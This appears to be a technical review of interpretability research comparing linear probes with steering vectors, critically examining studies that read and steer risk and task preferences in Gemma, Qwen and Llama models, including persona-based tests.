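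No linear probe does better in this example. The general formula for the best one, known as Fisher's discriminant, is *C*⁻¹*d*, where *C* is now the covariance within each class:

*C*⁻¹*d* = (1, −0.9) / 0.19

Only direction matters here, so we can compare the best probe, (1, −0.9), with the mean difference, (1, 0), by the angle between them. The cosine of that angle is 1/√1.81, or about 0.74, so they are about 42 degrees apart.

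Scaled to length one, the probe is (0.74, −0.67). Adding it raises the first coordinate by 0.74 and lowers the second by 0.67, even though liked and disliked options don't differ on the second. The negative weight helped the probe by cancelling noise, but there is no noise to cancel when steering. If later layers respond only to the first coordinate, adding the probe has about a quarter less effect than adding a mean-difference vector of the same length. If they use the second coordinate for something else, adding the probe also has a side effect.

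Despite this example, the mean difference may still be the wrong vector to add, because later layers might respond to some other combination of the coordinates. It also includes any other difference between the classes, so if the liked tasks happen to be shorter, it will partly represent length.

### Correcting the weights

Neuroscientists who decode brain recordings face the same problem. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe a case with two recording channels. One picks up the brain signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the heartbeat. The best decoder subtracts the second from the first, so both channels get equally large weights. A surgeon who used large weights to locate the signal could operate in the wrong place.

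Haufe and colleagues call the decoder's weights a filter and distinguish them from the pattern, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For a single linear probe, the pattern *a* is proportional to the covariance matrix times the weights:

*a* ∝ *C w*

In the two-coordinate example, multiplying the within-class covariance by (1, −0.9) gives (1 − 0.81, 0.9 − 0.9) = (0.19, 0), which points along the mean difference. The method specifies the covariance of all the activations, which gives the same direction.

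For a regression with no penalty, the pattern is *k*, the covariance of each coordinate with the score. With two classes, *k* points along the mean difference, so it is the natural counterpart to use when there are utility scores instead of classes. Zhu and colleagues and Gilg and colleagues both steer with the fitted weights instead.

Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on simulated data with 64 channels and a known true pattern. The signal made up 10% of the data, and the rest was a distractor and noise. Weights from an unpenalised classifier correlated with the true pattern at only 0.44. A Lasso-type penalty raised the correlation to 0.65 and a ridge-type penalty to 0.76. After the correction, all three correlations were at least 0.96. Haufe and colleagues also note that sparse weights don't imply a sparse signal, since a filter that uses a few channels may extract a signal present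 in many. The coordinates that Lasso keeps are therefore weak evidence about where a model represents risk.

The correction can't separate things that vary together. If a model dislikes harmful tasks, harmfulness and dislike both covary with its utility scores, so the pattern will contain both.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) derives a similar distinction from the way language models compute their output. At the end of the network, one vector *h* represents the text so far, and each word in the vocabulary has its own vector *u*. The probability of a word is proportional to exp(*h·u*).

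The difference between the word vectors for "queen" and "king" works as a probe, since its dot product with *h* gives the log-odds of "queen" over "king". A steering vector is the difference between the vectors for two texts, such as "She is the monarch of England" and "He is the monarch of England". Park and colleagues prove that, if gender has such a direction, adding it changes the gender of the next word but not concepts that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the word is English or French.

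Probes and steering vectors also change differently when the units change. If every *h* doubled and every *u* halved, each product *h·u* would stay the same, and so would all the model's probabilities. Many other transformations also leave the products and probabilities unchanged, including ones that change angles. Training depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine which angles are meaningful. The 42-degree angle in the example therefore depends on the coordinates.

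Park and colleagues choose a geometry in which independent concepts are at right angles, and they call it the causal inner product. In their experiments, the product of two probe directions *g* and *g′* is

*g*ᵀ Cov(*u*)⁻¹ *g′*

where Cov(*u*) is the covariance of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary. The steering vector for a concept is then Cov(*u*)⁻¹*g*. Like Haufe and colleagues, they turn a probe into a steering vector by multiplying it by a matrix, but they estimate the matrix from the vocabulary and not from activations.

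This result is hard to apply to preferences. It covers the last step of the network, but the most effective layers for steering are often in the middle, with many nonlinear steps after them. It also defines a concept by pairs of words that differ in nothing else, and no such pairs exist for "a gamble the model likes". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes a similar objection, using a model's internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge as its example. Park and colleagues also had to set part of the geometry by convention. The empirical support is in doubt too, because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the right angles appear almost everywhere, including where they shouldn't.

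### Testing the directions in between

Theory gives reasons to expect a gap between the best probe and the best steering vector, but its size is an empirical question. Sadeghi and Becker measured it in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They built a series of directions that runs from the probe to the mean difference:

*w*(λ) ∝ (*C* + λ*I*)⁻¹ *d*

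Here *C* is the covariance within classes and *d* is the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker express λ in units of τ, the average variance per coordinate, so that values are comparable between models. In the two-coordinate example τ is 1, and the angle to the mean difference shrinks from 42 degrees at λ = 0 to 24 degrees at λ = τ and 5 degrees at λ = 10τ. Ridge regression on two classes produces exactly this series of directions as its penalty grows, so a researcher who sets the penalty for the best predictions is also choosing a direction from the series.

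They tested 13 values of λ, plus the mean difference, on two concepts. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering changed the log-probability of a true answer minus that of the most likely false one. For sentiment, the model read the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and they measured how much steering changed the log-odds of eight positive words, such as "great", against eight negative ones.

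A direction can seem powerful just because it disrupts the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared all the directions at the same level of side effect, measured as the average change in next-token probabilities (the KL divergence) on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. For each model and concept, they set this level to the side effect of the mean-difference direction at one small steering strength.

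Probing worked best near λ = τ in all six combinations of model and concept, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference was a much worse probe, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is closer to the mean difference.

Steering with the probe instead of the mean difference lost more effect for truthfulness than for sentiment. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect, and no direction clearly beat the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two did better than either. When Sadeghi and Becker chose the best direction on one set of reviews and tested it on another, it had 27% to 56% more effect than the mean difference.

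Much of that sentiment result arose because the probe was fitted to the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only 24 words and the closing phrase. In a control experiment, Sadeghi and Becker fitted the directions to the steering prompts instead. For truthfulness, they also matched the texts by dropping an instruction that had appeared only in the steering prompt. The table gives the effect of steering at λ = τ as a multiple of the mean difference's effect at the same level of side effect.

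| Concept | Model | Original texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 |

With matched texts, the sentiment probe became a weak steering vector in Llama and Qwen, and the advantage of the in-between directions disappeared in Llama and Gemma. In all six combinations, the best direction for steering was still closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing. But the mean difference isn't always the better vector. For truthfulness in Gemma, its effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19 without the instruction, and the direction at λ = τ then had a larger effect.

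The main pattern also held across layers. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, giving 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, steering worked best with directions closer to the mean difference, by a criterion that allows the best regions for probing and steering to overlap. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer the model towards true answers at all.

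The sweep also shows that a layer where a probe reads a property well can be a poor place to steer it. For truthfulness in Llama, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.95 at layer 10 and 0.94 at layer 28, but adding the mean difference raised the margin for true answers by 0.46 at layer 10 and only 0.01 at layer 28. The gap in steering is large, though the comparison is rough because each layer had its own side-effect budget.

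Most of these results can be explained by assuming that behaviour responds only to the part of the push that lies along the mean difference. A direction's effect should then depend on its cosine with the mean difference and on how hard a push the budget allows. At the probe end, the cosines were only 0.25 to 0.46, and the budget allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. Predictions from this rule correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 or higher in all six combinations. The predictions were too low for sentiment in Llama and Qwen, so some other component of the push also had an effect there.

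The gap between steering with the mean difference and steering with the probe's direction can be small. Sadeghi and Becker also built a direction for "unknown" from factual questions that each model could or couldn't answer. On questions that the model got wrong with inconsistent answers, steering with the mean difference raised the rate of "I don't know" by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Steering with the probe's direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points.

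None of these concepts is a preference inferred from choices, and the side-effect budget only controls disruption on neutral text. Still, the pattern is consistent enough to change how researchers should use a regression on utility scores. The penalty that predicts best is a sensible choice for reading preferences, but for steering it is better to try several penalties, along with the covariance *k*, and compare their effects on choices at the same level of side effect. Moving a direction to another model may widen the gap, since probes kept more of their performance than mean differences did in most of Sadeghi and Becker's transfers.

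### Activations from before the answer

The matched-text control suggests that the source of the activations can matter as much as the formula applied to them. Ye, Ran and colleagues tested this directly in *Where Steering Signals Come From*. They built vectors to make three models mention a given thing (such as coffee), write in a given style, refuse requests or talk nonsense. They counted an attempt as a success if another language model judged that the output showed the target behaviour and was still readable. They varied the text and tokens used to build each vector, and reported the average success rate at the best layers and strength.

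| Text behind the vector | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best vectors came from the last token before the answer, when the model had its instructions but had not started writing. The worst came from having the model read, without the instruction, answers that displayed the behaviour.

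The row for the full exchange doesn't seem to fit, because averaging over all the tokens worked much better there than taking the last one. Ye and colleagues explain that a model halfway through an emoji-filled answer is also about to write more emojis, so the average includes many tokens that come just before an emoji. To test this, they used 16 tasks in which the behaviour ends once the answer appears, such as giving the opposite of "big". Vectors from just before the answer steered far better than vectors from text that included it.

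They also removed from the vectors built from answers the component along a direction estimated from the moments before an answer. For the average over the full exchange, success fell from 0.52 to 0.31 in Gemma, from 0.53 to 0.33 in Qwen and from 0.23 to 0.15 in Llama. Removing a component known to steer should weaken any vector that contains it, so the drop mainly confirms that these vectors contained it.

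An activation recorded just before the answer also reflects the question and the chat format. Ye and colleagues removed much of this extra information by subtracting a second activation, recorded from the final question and the opening words of the reply, without the instruction or examples. With vectors built by averaging, the success rate in Gemma was 0.86, compared with 0.60 when they subtracted activations from ordinary contrasting prompts and 0.29 with no subtraction. Results also improved in Llama and Qwen.

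These success rates are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best settings in a large search. The targets were also limited to what the model says or how it says it, and a preference between options may work differently. Even so, the results support recording activations at the end of the user's message, just before the answer begins, as Gilg and colleagues do.

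## Steering with the fitted direction: risk preferences in Gemma 2

Zhu and colleagues carry out the whole procedure on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, from thousands of choices to a vector that changes new ones. The last step is the hardest to interpret, because a vector can change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to risk.

### From gambles to a vector

Every gamble in the chain of choices pays $0, $50 or $100, so the probabilities of these three outcomes describe it completely. Economists draw such gambles as points in a triangle. At each corner one outcome is certain, and at the centre all three are equally likely. After Gemma had made 3,000 choices, Zhu and colleagues smoothed the chain's visits into a surface over the triangle. The surface is higher where Gemma's preference is stronger.

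For each layer, they then fitted their Lasso regression to predict this surface from the activations on the prompt that asked for a single word on a gamble's appeal. They scaled the weights to length one to get a chain vector for that layer, which they added with multipliers between −900 and +900.

The regression target isn't purely a measure of risk preference, though. If *p*₁₀₀ and *p*₀ are the probabilities of $100 and $0, a gamble's expected value in dollars is

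50 + 50 · (*p*₁₀₀ − *p*₀)

All gambles with equal chances of $100 and $0 pay $50 on average. They lie on a line from a certain $50 to a coin toss between $0 and $100, and only the risk changes along it. A taste for risk would appear as a preference that grows toward the coin toss. Moving from the $0 corner to the $100 corner, however, raises the average payoff. Because the fit covers the whole triangle, the vector may partly represent a preference for more money. Removing the effect of expected value before the fit would have separated this preference from a taste for risk.

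Zhu and colleagues also found that neither expected utility theory nor cumulative prospect theory captured Gemma's preferences. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, predicts that equally attractive gambles lie on straight, parallel lines in the triangle. Cumulative prospect theory, which describes how people depart from that account, predicts lines that fan out. The mismatch with both theories makes it less clear what "more risk-seeking" should mean for this model.

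### The two comparison vectors

Zhu and colleagues compared the chain vector with two others. To fit the price vector, they used the same activations and regression but replaced the chain's preferences with Gemma's stated prices for playing each gamble, which they treat as certainty equivalents.

The word vector is the average activation for 20 words associated with risk minus the average for 19 words associated with safety, so it is calculated without using any choices. The first list includes "loss" and the second includes "gain", so the vector partly contrasts bad outcomes with good ones. It also represents the presence of danger more than a liking for it, so steering towards "danger" could easily make a model more cautious.

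Matched choices would have been a stronger baseline for the chain vector than a list of isolated words. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives an example with a choice between $10 now and $100 in a week. The model reads the same question twice, once followed by the letter for taking the money now and once by the letter for waiting. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels most of what the two texts share. A version for risk would offer the same two gambles each time and vary which letter stood for the riskier one. The chain vector beat the word list, but that is little evidence about whether it would beat a contrast of this kind.

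If choices and prices both measure one underlying risk preference, the chain and price vectors should point in similar directions. Their correlation was −0.63 at layer 1, where adding one vector would partly subtract the other, and rose to only 0.64 at layer 41, where they share about 41% of their variance. Because Lasso's choice of coordinates can be arbitrary, these low correlations neither rule out a single underlying preference nor support one. Correlating the prices with the chain's preferences across gambles would be a more direct test, but Zhu and colleagues show the two only as a pair of shaded triangles.

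They interpret the rising correlation as growing agreement at deeper levels of processing. A simpler explanation is that, in late layers, both regressions may be detecting which word Gemma is about to use to describe the gamble's appeal. The recording prompt calls for a one-word answer, and activations close to the output mostly encode the next word.

### Choices between four classic gambles

The first test used four choices from research on human decisions, each between a gamble and a sure amount.

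| Gamble | Expected value | Sure amount | Typical human choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning $4,000 | $3,200 | $3,000 | Sure amount |
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $5 | Gamble |
| 80% chance of losing $4,000 | −$3,200 | −$3,000 | Gamble |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$5 | Sure amount |

People tend to take risks when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and to play safe when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. The set is a reasonable test of transfer because the gambles used to fit the direction had no losses and no prize above $100.

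Zhu and colleagues measured the effect at each layer with a quantity they call steerability:

Steerability = ¼ · Σ (*p*₊ − *p*₋)

Here *p*₊ is the probability that Gemma takes the gamble with a multiplier of +900, *p*₋ is the probability with −900, and the sum runs over the four choices. A value of 1 would mean that steering completely reversed every choice. A value of 0.25 could mean that one choice reversed and three stayed the same, or that all four shifted by 25 percentage points.

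The best layer was 41 for the word vector and 39 for both the price and chain vectors. At those layers, the price and chain vectors moved choices in the expected direction with both positive and negative multipliers, while the word vector had little effect.

The researchers chose the best layer using the same four gambles they used to report the effect. If steering did nothing and the 42 layers gave independent, random results, the best layer's result would typically be about 2.2 standard deviations above zero. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the actual upward bias is probably smaller. Choosing the layer on a separate set of gambles would have removed the bias with little extra work.

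The position of the best layers is a bigger problem. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, according to Google's technical report *Gemma 2* (2024), so at most three layers remain after layer 39 and at most one after layer 41. A vector added this late can change the probabilities of "A" and "B" almost directly, after the model has largely finished comparing the options.

In the sample test prompt that Zhu and colleagues give, the gamble is option A. If it was option A in all four choices, any vector that favoured "A" over "B" would make Gemma appear to prefer risk. Even a random vector could do this. Each activation has 3,584 coordinates, so a random vector of length one has a typical component of 1/√3584, or about 1/60, along any given direction. Multiplied by 900, that component becomes 15. The effect on the answer depends on the scale of Gemma's activations, so a researcher would have to test random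 vectors to measure it.

Repeating the test with the options swapped would show whether steering favours the gamble or the letter. The opposite effect of negative steering doesn't show this, because subtracting a vector that makes "A" more likely will usually make "A" less likely, whatever the vector represents. The word vector is a rough control, since adding it at the same size near the output hardly changed the choices. But one vector isn't enough to tell how much the effects of random vectors vary.

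The replication on Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a smaller model, raises the same question. The model chose the gamble with 100% probability in all four cases, and no vector had more than a negligible effect. Zhu and colleagues call this a ceiling effect, which explains why positive steering couldn't increase the probability but not why negative steering didn't lower it. A model that always answered "A" would produce the same result if the gamble always came first.

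### Ratings of everyday risks

In the second test, Gemma rated, from 1 to 7, the riskiness of 150 everyday events such as bungee jumping, betting on horses and passing off someone else's work as one's own. Zhu and colleagues again chose the best layer for each vector, this time the one where the average rating differed most between positive and negative steering. They then compared the vectors using paired t-tests across the events. The table ranks the vectors by effect and gives the t-statistic for each comparison.

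| Model and sign of steering | Largest to smallest effect | Chain vs price | Chain vs words | Price vs words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, positive | Chain, price, words | 2.41 | 88.95 | 38.90 |
| 9B, negative | Chain, words, price | 16.07 | 11.40 | 16.70 |
| 2B, positive | Chain, words, price | 55.63 | 35.35 | 27.22 |
| 2B, negative | Chain, words, price | 100.00 | 11.47 | 89.19 |

The chain vector had the largest effect in every row, but the word vector had a larger effect than the price vector in three of the four. This contradicts the conclusion in Zhu and colleagues' discussion that both vectors fitted to behaviour consistently outperformed the word vector in all three kinds of test. Fitting a vector to the model's answers about gambles therefore doesn't guarantee a stronger effect than making one from a simple list of words.

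The evidence for the chain vector's advantage over the price vector under positive steering is also weaker than reported. Zhu and colleagues give p < 0.01 for t(149) = 2.41, but the usual two-sided test gives about 0.017. A one-sided test gives about 0.009, but they don't say they used one. The mean difference between the two vectors' effects is about a fifth of a standard deviation of the paired differences.

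The very large t-statistics are evidence that one vector moved ratings more than another across many events, but not that a second chain of 3,000 choices would produce an equally effective vector. Testing that would require several independent chains, with a new vector from each.

In the 9B model, the best layer for ratings was 2 with the word vector, 28 with the price vector and 8 with the chain vector. Zhu and colleagues contrast these with the late layers that worked best for choices, and suggest that the model perceives risk before it decides what to do about it. They compare this to evidence that people also perceive before they decide.

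That interpretation fits the chain vector in the 9B model but little else. The price vector in that model worked best at layer 28, which is two-thirds of the way through the network, not early. In the 2B model, which has 26 layers, both vectors worked best at layer 15. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a similar relative depth to the 9B model, but the chain vector's best layer was 19% of the way through the 9B model and 58% of the way through the 2B model.

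The steering strength is another possible explanation. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) gives the typical length of an activation in Gemma 2 2B as about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. A vector of length 900 would be 12 times the first length and nearly 5 times the second. The lengths in the 9B model may be quite different, but the same multiplier is unlikely to be equally disruptive at every layer. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that steering Gemma 2 2B on multiple-choice questions generally worked better at later layers, and that large multipliers reduced accuracy at early ones.

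A push that damages the model could affect the two tests differently. The model might give the same default letter whether the vector is added or subtracted, which would put steerability for choices near zero, while its ratings still moved towards different numbers. The word vector may also work well at an early layer because activations there still represent individual words closely, so adding it may resemble inserting words about danger into the description of the event. Measuring the effect with the push set to the same fraction of each layer's usual activation length would help to separate these explanations from a real difference between perception and decision.

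### Completing sentences

In the third test, Gemma continued sentences such as "I think cheating on an exam", with the vector added at the final layer as it wrote. Zhu and colleagues present the results as word clouds and a few examples, without scoring the answers. With positive steering, the chain vector produced milder judgements. Gemma called taking an extra TV cable connection without paying "a slightly more minor offense compared to some other types of theft" with positive steering, and "not ethical" with negative steering.

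Other examples fit the intended meaning less clearly. Under positive steering with the chain vector, the output still described cheating as "a very bad idea". With the price vector, the output described riding a motorcycle as "absolutely amazing" under negative steering, which should have made the model more cautious, and as "rewarding but risky" under positive steering.

At the final layer, the model has little left to compute except the probabilities of the next word. Steering there mostly changes how likely particular words are, and the same words can appear whatever the sentence is about. In the examples for the chain and price vectors, "slightly" appears in three of the six positive completions and "not" in four of the six negative ones. Neither word appears in the opposite set.

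"Slightly" and "not" would both be natural answers to the recording prompt, which asked for one word on how much a gamble appealed. If Gemma tended to answer "slightly" for gambles it favoured and "not" for those it didn't, a regression on late activations could find the difference between those words. Adding the vector would then make the model's language milder or more negative without changing its attitude to risk. Twelve selected examples can't establish this, but Zhu and colleagues could check it by listing Gemma's one-word answers and finding which words the vector makes more likely.

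### The missing controls

Zhu and colleagues report no results for random vectors of the same length. Work on other models suggests that this comparison matters, especially for the ratings. Kocielnik and colleagues found that vectors built from a model's choices in a game shifted its answers to risk questionnaires by a median of 1.8 times the standard deviation for random vectors, well below their threshold of 3.5. Their questionnaires differ from Gemma's ratings, but the result shows that a shift in self-reports can be too small to distinguish from the effect of a random vector.

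There is no measure of fluency either. The sentence completions are readable at a multiplier of 900, which suggests that steering at the final layer preserves fluency, but doesn't show the same for layer 8, where the chain vector had its largest effect on ratings. The choice test can't detect a loss of fluency because it uses only the probabilities of "A" and "B", rescaled to add up to one. If steering left a 0.6% chance of "A", a 0.4% chance of "B" and a 99% chance of something else, the result would count as a 60% preference for option A. The ratings have the same weakness because their calculation includes only the digits from 1 to 7.

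The study also gives no measure of how well the regressions performed on gambles that weren't used to fit them. The experiment shows that some of the vectors changed Gemma's answers, but without such a measure it isn't clear that the vector at any particular layer contains much information about Gemma's preferences.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the link between preferences inferred from behaviour and the corresponding activations needs more theoretical and mechanistic work. They also note that how well steering works depends heavily on the layer, that choosing a good layer is still an open problem, and that the method requires access to a model's weights.

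### Other experiments on the same model

Two other studies of Gemma-2-9B include some of the missing controls. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had the model play a slot machine that returned three times the stake 30% of the time, so it lost ten cents per dollar bet on average. They recorded the model's activations as it chose each bet. They also compared each bet's size with what was usual for the same balance and stage of the game, to keep a low balance from being mistaken for boldness.

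Their steering vector was the average activation in the boldest quarter of rounds minus the average in the most cautious quarter. They added it at layers 16 to 21, at no more than 9% of the usual activation length. Gemma then bet a larger share of its balance, and the increase was greater than with random vectors of the same size. Removing the component of the activations along this vector lowered the share by 3.7 percentage points.

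Lee and colleagues chose these layers because the effect was largest there, so its size is probably exaggerated. Even so, the comparison with random vectors is better evidence that something related to betting affects Gemma's choices, and it places the effect much earlier than layer 39. The vector's influence also extended beyond one game. The effect was in the predicted direction in seven of the ten planned combinations of vector and task, but the target set before the experiment was eight.

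Steering with a direction from a regression that predicted how aggressively Gemma bet had no more effect than steering with random vectors. The regression explained only about 17% of the variation in held-out slot-machine games, so the poor result may be partly due to a weak fit. But the chain vector also consists of regression weights, so the result is still a reason to be cautious about it. The mean difference in activations between gambles that Gemma liked and disliked would be an easy comparison to add.

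Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, tested whether steering changed answers that it should have left alone. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. As they increased a feature associated with avoidance and caution, the probability that Gemma would choose US Treasury bonds over a stock market fund rose smoothly.

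Chen and colleagues then offered two projects with the same risk but net present values of $12 million and $7 million. Caution shouldn't affect this choice, and Gemma picked the more valuable project at every steering strength. The bonds had been option 2 in the earlier choice, but the better project was option 1, so a feature that merely favoured the answer "2" would have pushed Gemma towards the worse project. When they instead used the prompt to ask for more risk aversion, Gemma eventually chose the worse project.

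The equivalent test for the chain vector would be a choice between a guaranteed $10 and a guaranteed $5, presented in both orders. Chen and colleagues identified their feature from its response to text, without fitting it to any choices, and it still changed how Gemma chose between investments. The failure of the word vector therefore does not show that a vector must be fitted to choices in order to change them.

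## Ruling out topic and wording: task preferences in Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5

Gemma-3-27B prefers maths problems and fiction, and it strongly avoids harmful requests. A probe could therefore predict many of its choices just by detecting that a task is a maths problem, without detecting the model's preference for it. High accuracy doesn't rule this out. If differences between topics made up half of the variance in the utility scores, a probe that detected only each task's topic could reach a correlation of √0.5, about 0.71.

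Such a probe would be reading a descriptive representation. Gilg and colleagues define an evaluative representation as one that tracks how favourable an option is to the model in its current context. A prompt can distinguish the two by changing what the model prefers while the task stays the same. The probe's score should then follow the change in preference only if the probe reads an evaluative representation.

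### Unseen topics and a text encoder

On tasks not used to fit it, the ridge probe's predictions correlated with the utility scores at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen-3.5-122B, a much larger model. When Gilg and colleagues held out each topic in turn, the correlations fell only to 0.834 and 0.872, so the probe must have learned more than which topics the models prefer.

It could still have learned a descriptive property that many topics share, such as harmfulness. Tasks about computer security or manipulating other models are often harmful, so a harm detector fitted to some of these topics would work on the rest.

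A text encoder never has to choose between tasks, so its score shows roughly how well preferences can be predicted from task descriptions alone. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the same project, used an encoder with only 22 million parameters. On unseen topics it reached a correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.82 for Gemma's own activations. One reader objected that such a small encoder wasn't a fair baseline. A rerun with an 8-billion-parameter encoder came close to the 0.63 reached by Gemma's base model, the version before any training as an assistant.

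In the later paper, the probes for both models still beat the larger encoder, by a wider margin on unseen topics than on familiar ones. But content evidently explains much more of the preferences than the first baseline suggested. Gemma might also beat the encoder because the activations of a 27-billion-parameter model capture more about the tasks, such as how hard a problem is. The discussion under the earlier report includes a way to test this, by predicting one model's preferences from another model's activations. If each model's own activations predicted its preferences best, a generally better representation of the tasks couldn't be the reason.

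Gilg and colleagues found better evidence against the topic explanation by removing the fitted direction from the recorded activations, fitting a new probe to what remained, and repeating the process. The later probes predicted scores almost as well as the first on familiar topics, but accuracy on unseen topics collapsed after the first removal. This suggests that the first direction contains most of the information that generalises, and that the later ones rely on facts about particular topics.

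### Changing the preference but not the task

In the simplest test of the second kind, a prompt tells the model that it adores cheese, or that it hates cheese. The earlier report covers eight such subjects, including cats, gardening and rainy weather, with six tasks written for each. For each task, the researchers measured how much the prompt changed both the probe's score and the model's probability of choosing the task. On tasks about the subject in the prompt, the two changes correlated at about 0.95. Gilg and colleagues report the same figure in the later paper, and the result holds for both Gemma and Qwen.

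A correlation that high is weaker evidence than it looks, because half of the prompts push preferences up and half push them down, so a probe that got only the direction right could still produce a high correlation. Over all tasks, including those unrelated to the prompt, the correlation in the earlier report was 0.65. The researchers also measured a full new set of utility scores under each prompt. These scores correlated at only 0.11 with the original ones, but the original probe's predictions from activations recorded under the new prompts correlated with them at 0.63.

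A harder version sets two preferences against each other. The prompt says that the model loves cheese and finds maths tedious, or the reverse, and the task is a maths problem about cheese. Nothing in the prompt specifies which preference should take priority. Across 48 such prompts, changes in the probe's score still had a correlation of 0.88 with changes in choice.

The most fine-grained version uses two ten-sentence biographies that differ in only one sentence, which expresses either an interest in a subject or a distaste for it. Gilg and colleagues compared the probe's scores for 50 tasks under the two biographies to find the task whose score the interest raised most relative to the distaste. This was the intended task in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. According to *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the intended task came second to a similar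 one in each of Gemma's four misses.

All of this rules out a probe that uses only the task, but not one that uses the whole conversation, because "the prompt praises cheese and this task is about cheese" is also a description of its content. Addressing that possibility requires giving the encoder the same prompt as the model.

### A persona that prefers harm

A persona is a character that a model plays, and the default persona of most chatbots is a helpful assistant. Gilg and colleagues wrote a prompt for an "evil" persona who enjoys cruelty for its own sake and finds constructive tasks disgusting. They then paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless request on the same topic. After each request, they inserted a reply that carried it out, as though the model had written it, and applied the probe at the end of the reply.

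The table gives the average score for the harmful version minus the average for the harmless one. The researchers gave the encoder the same conversations, including the persona prompt, and fitted its probe to the same utility scores.

| Persona | Gemma's activations | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | −4.52 | −3.23 |
| Evil | +1.15 | −1.01 |

The ranking reverses under the evil persona with Gemma's activations but not with the encoder, even though the encoder's input included the prompt. A persona prompt alone isn't enough to cause the reversal, since the gap shrank but kept its sign under a control persona called Aura, an AI that believes it has subjective experience.

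However, the contrast with the encoder is smaller than the difference in sign suggests. The evil prompt removed about 69% of the encoder's gap between harmful and harmless tasks, so the encoder's score also responded strongly to the persona. Other prompts did reverse its ranking. For example, a prompt telling the model to lie reversed the encoder's ranking of true and false statements. Gilg and colleagues accept that a probe on an encoder may pick up some evaluative structure, since they fitted it to preferences.

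Gilg and colleagues also found a clear reversal on harmful tasks in only one of four settings, when they applied the probe to Gemma after the reply. In the other three, the gap moved towards zero without crossing it. After the user's request, the encoder separated harmful from harmless tasks better than the models' own activations did. The reversal is the result that most clearly distinguishes valuation from description, and they haven't yet shown it in Qwen or at the token where they fitted the probe.

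### Seven personas and one probe

If Gemma encoded each persona's preferences in a separate direction, a probe fitted to the Assistant would not predict the other personas' preferences. Gilg and colleagues tested this with the Assistant and six other personas: Aura, a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker and the evil persona. They chose these from a larger set so that their preferences would differ. For each persona, they measured new utility scores and recorded new activations.

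The baseline is the correlation between the Assistant's utility scores and the other persona's. A probe that kept predicting the Assistant's preferences under every persona should score about the same. The evil persona is the most informative case because its scores correlate negatively with the Assistant's (−0.146), but the predictions of the Assistant's probe correlated positively with them (+0.243). The Assistant's probe also beat the baseline for the other five personas. Probes fitted to any of the seven personas did the same when tested on any other.

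A probe could beat this baseline without responding to the persona. The Assistant's scores reflect both preferences that most personas share and preferences specific to the Assistant. If the probe picked up only the shared preferences, such as a dislike of garbled requests, it would match another persona's scores better than the Assistant's full set does. A stricter baseline would be the same probe's scores for the same tasks without the persona prompt. For the evil persona, the reversal on harmful tasks is separate evidence that the probe's scores respond to the persona.

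The transfer is also limited in size. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for about 6% of the variance in the evil persona's preferences. When Gilg and colleagues moved probes between the six personas other than the Assistant, the predictions still matched the preferences of the persona the probe was trained on (average correlation 0.67) better than those of the persona being tested (0.43).

The evil result has not been stable either. The earlier report includes a sadist with the same name and much the same prompt, but there the Assistant's probe predicted his preferences at −0.16. The two studies used different sets of tasks and slightly different tokens and layers. Because the sign changed under such small differences, +0.243 is hard to rely on. However, a probe fitted to a villain persona in the earlier report predicted the sadist's preferences at 0.68. Variety in the data seems to help, since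 fitting to four personas instead of one, with the number of tasks fixed at 2,000, raised the average transfer from 0.49 to 0.71.

The personas so far came from prompts. Further training can also put a character into a model's weights, and the evidence conflicts on whether a probe fitted to the original model still works after that. Gilg and colleagues fitted a probe to Llama-3.1-8B and applied it to eleven versions that other researchers had trained to be, for example, sarcastic or remorseful. The probe beat the baseline for all eleven, although they used the best layer for each character, which inflates the result. They also trained Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist and fitted a probe to each version. Each probe predicted its own version's preferences well, at 0.94 for the original and 0.71 for the sadist. But the original model's probe predicted the sadist's preferences at −0.10, and the sadist's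 probe predicted the original model's at +0.05.

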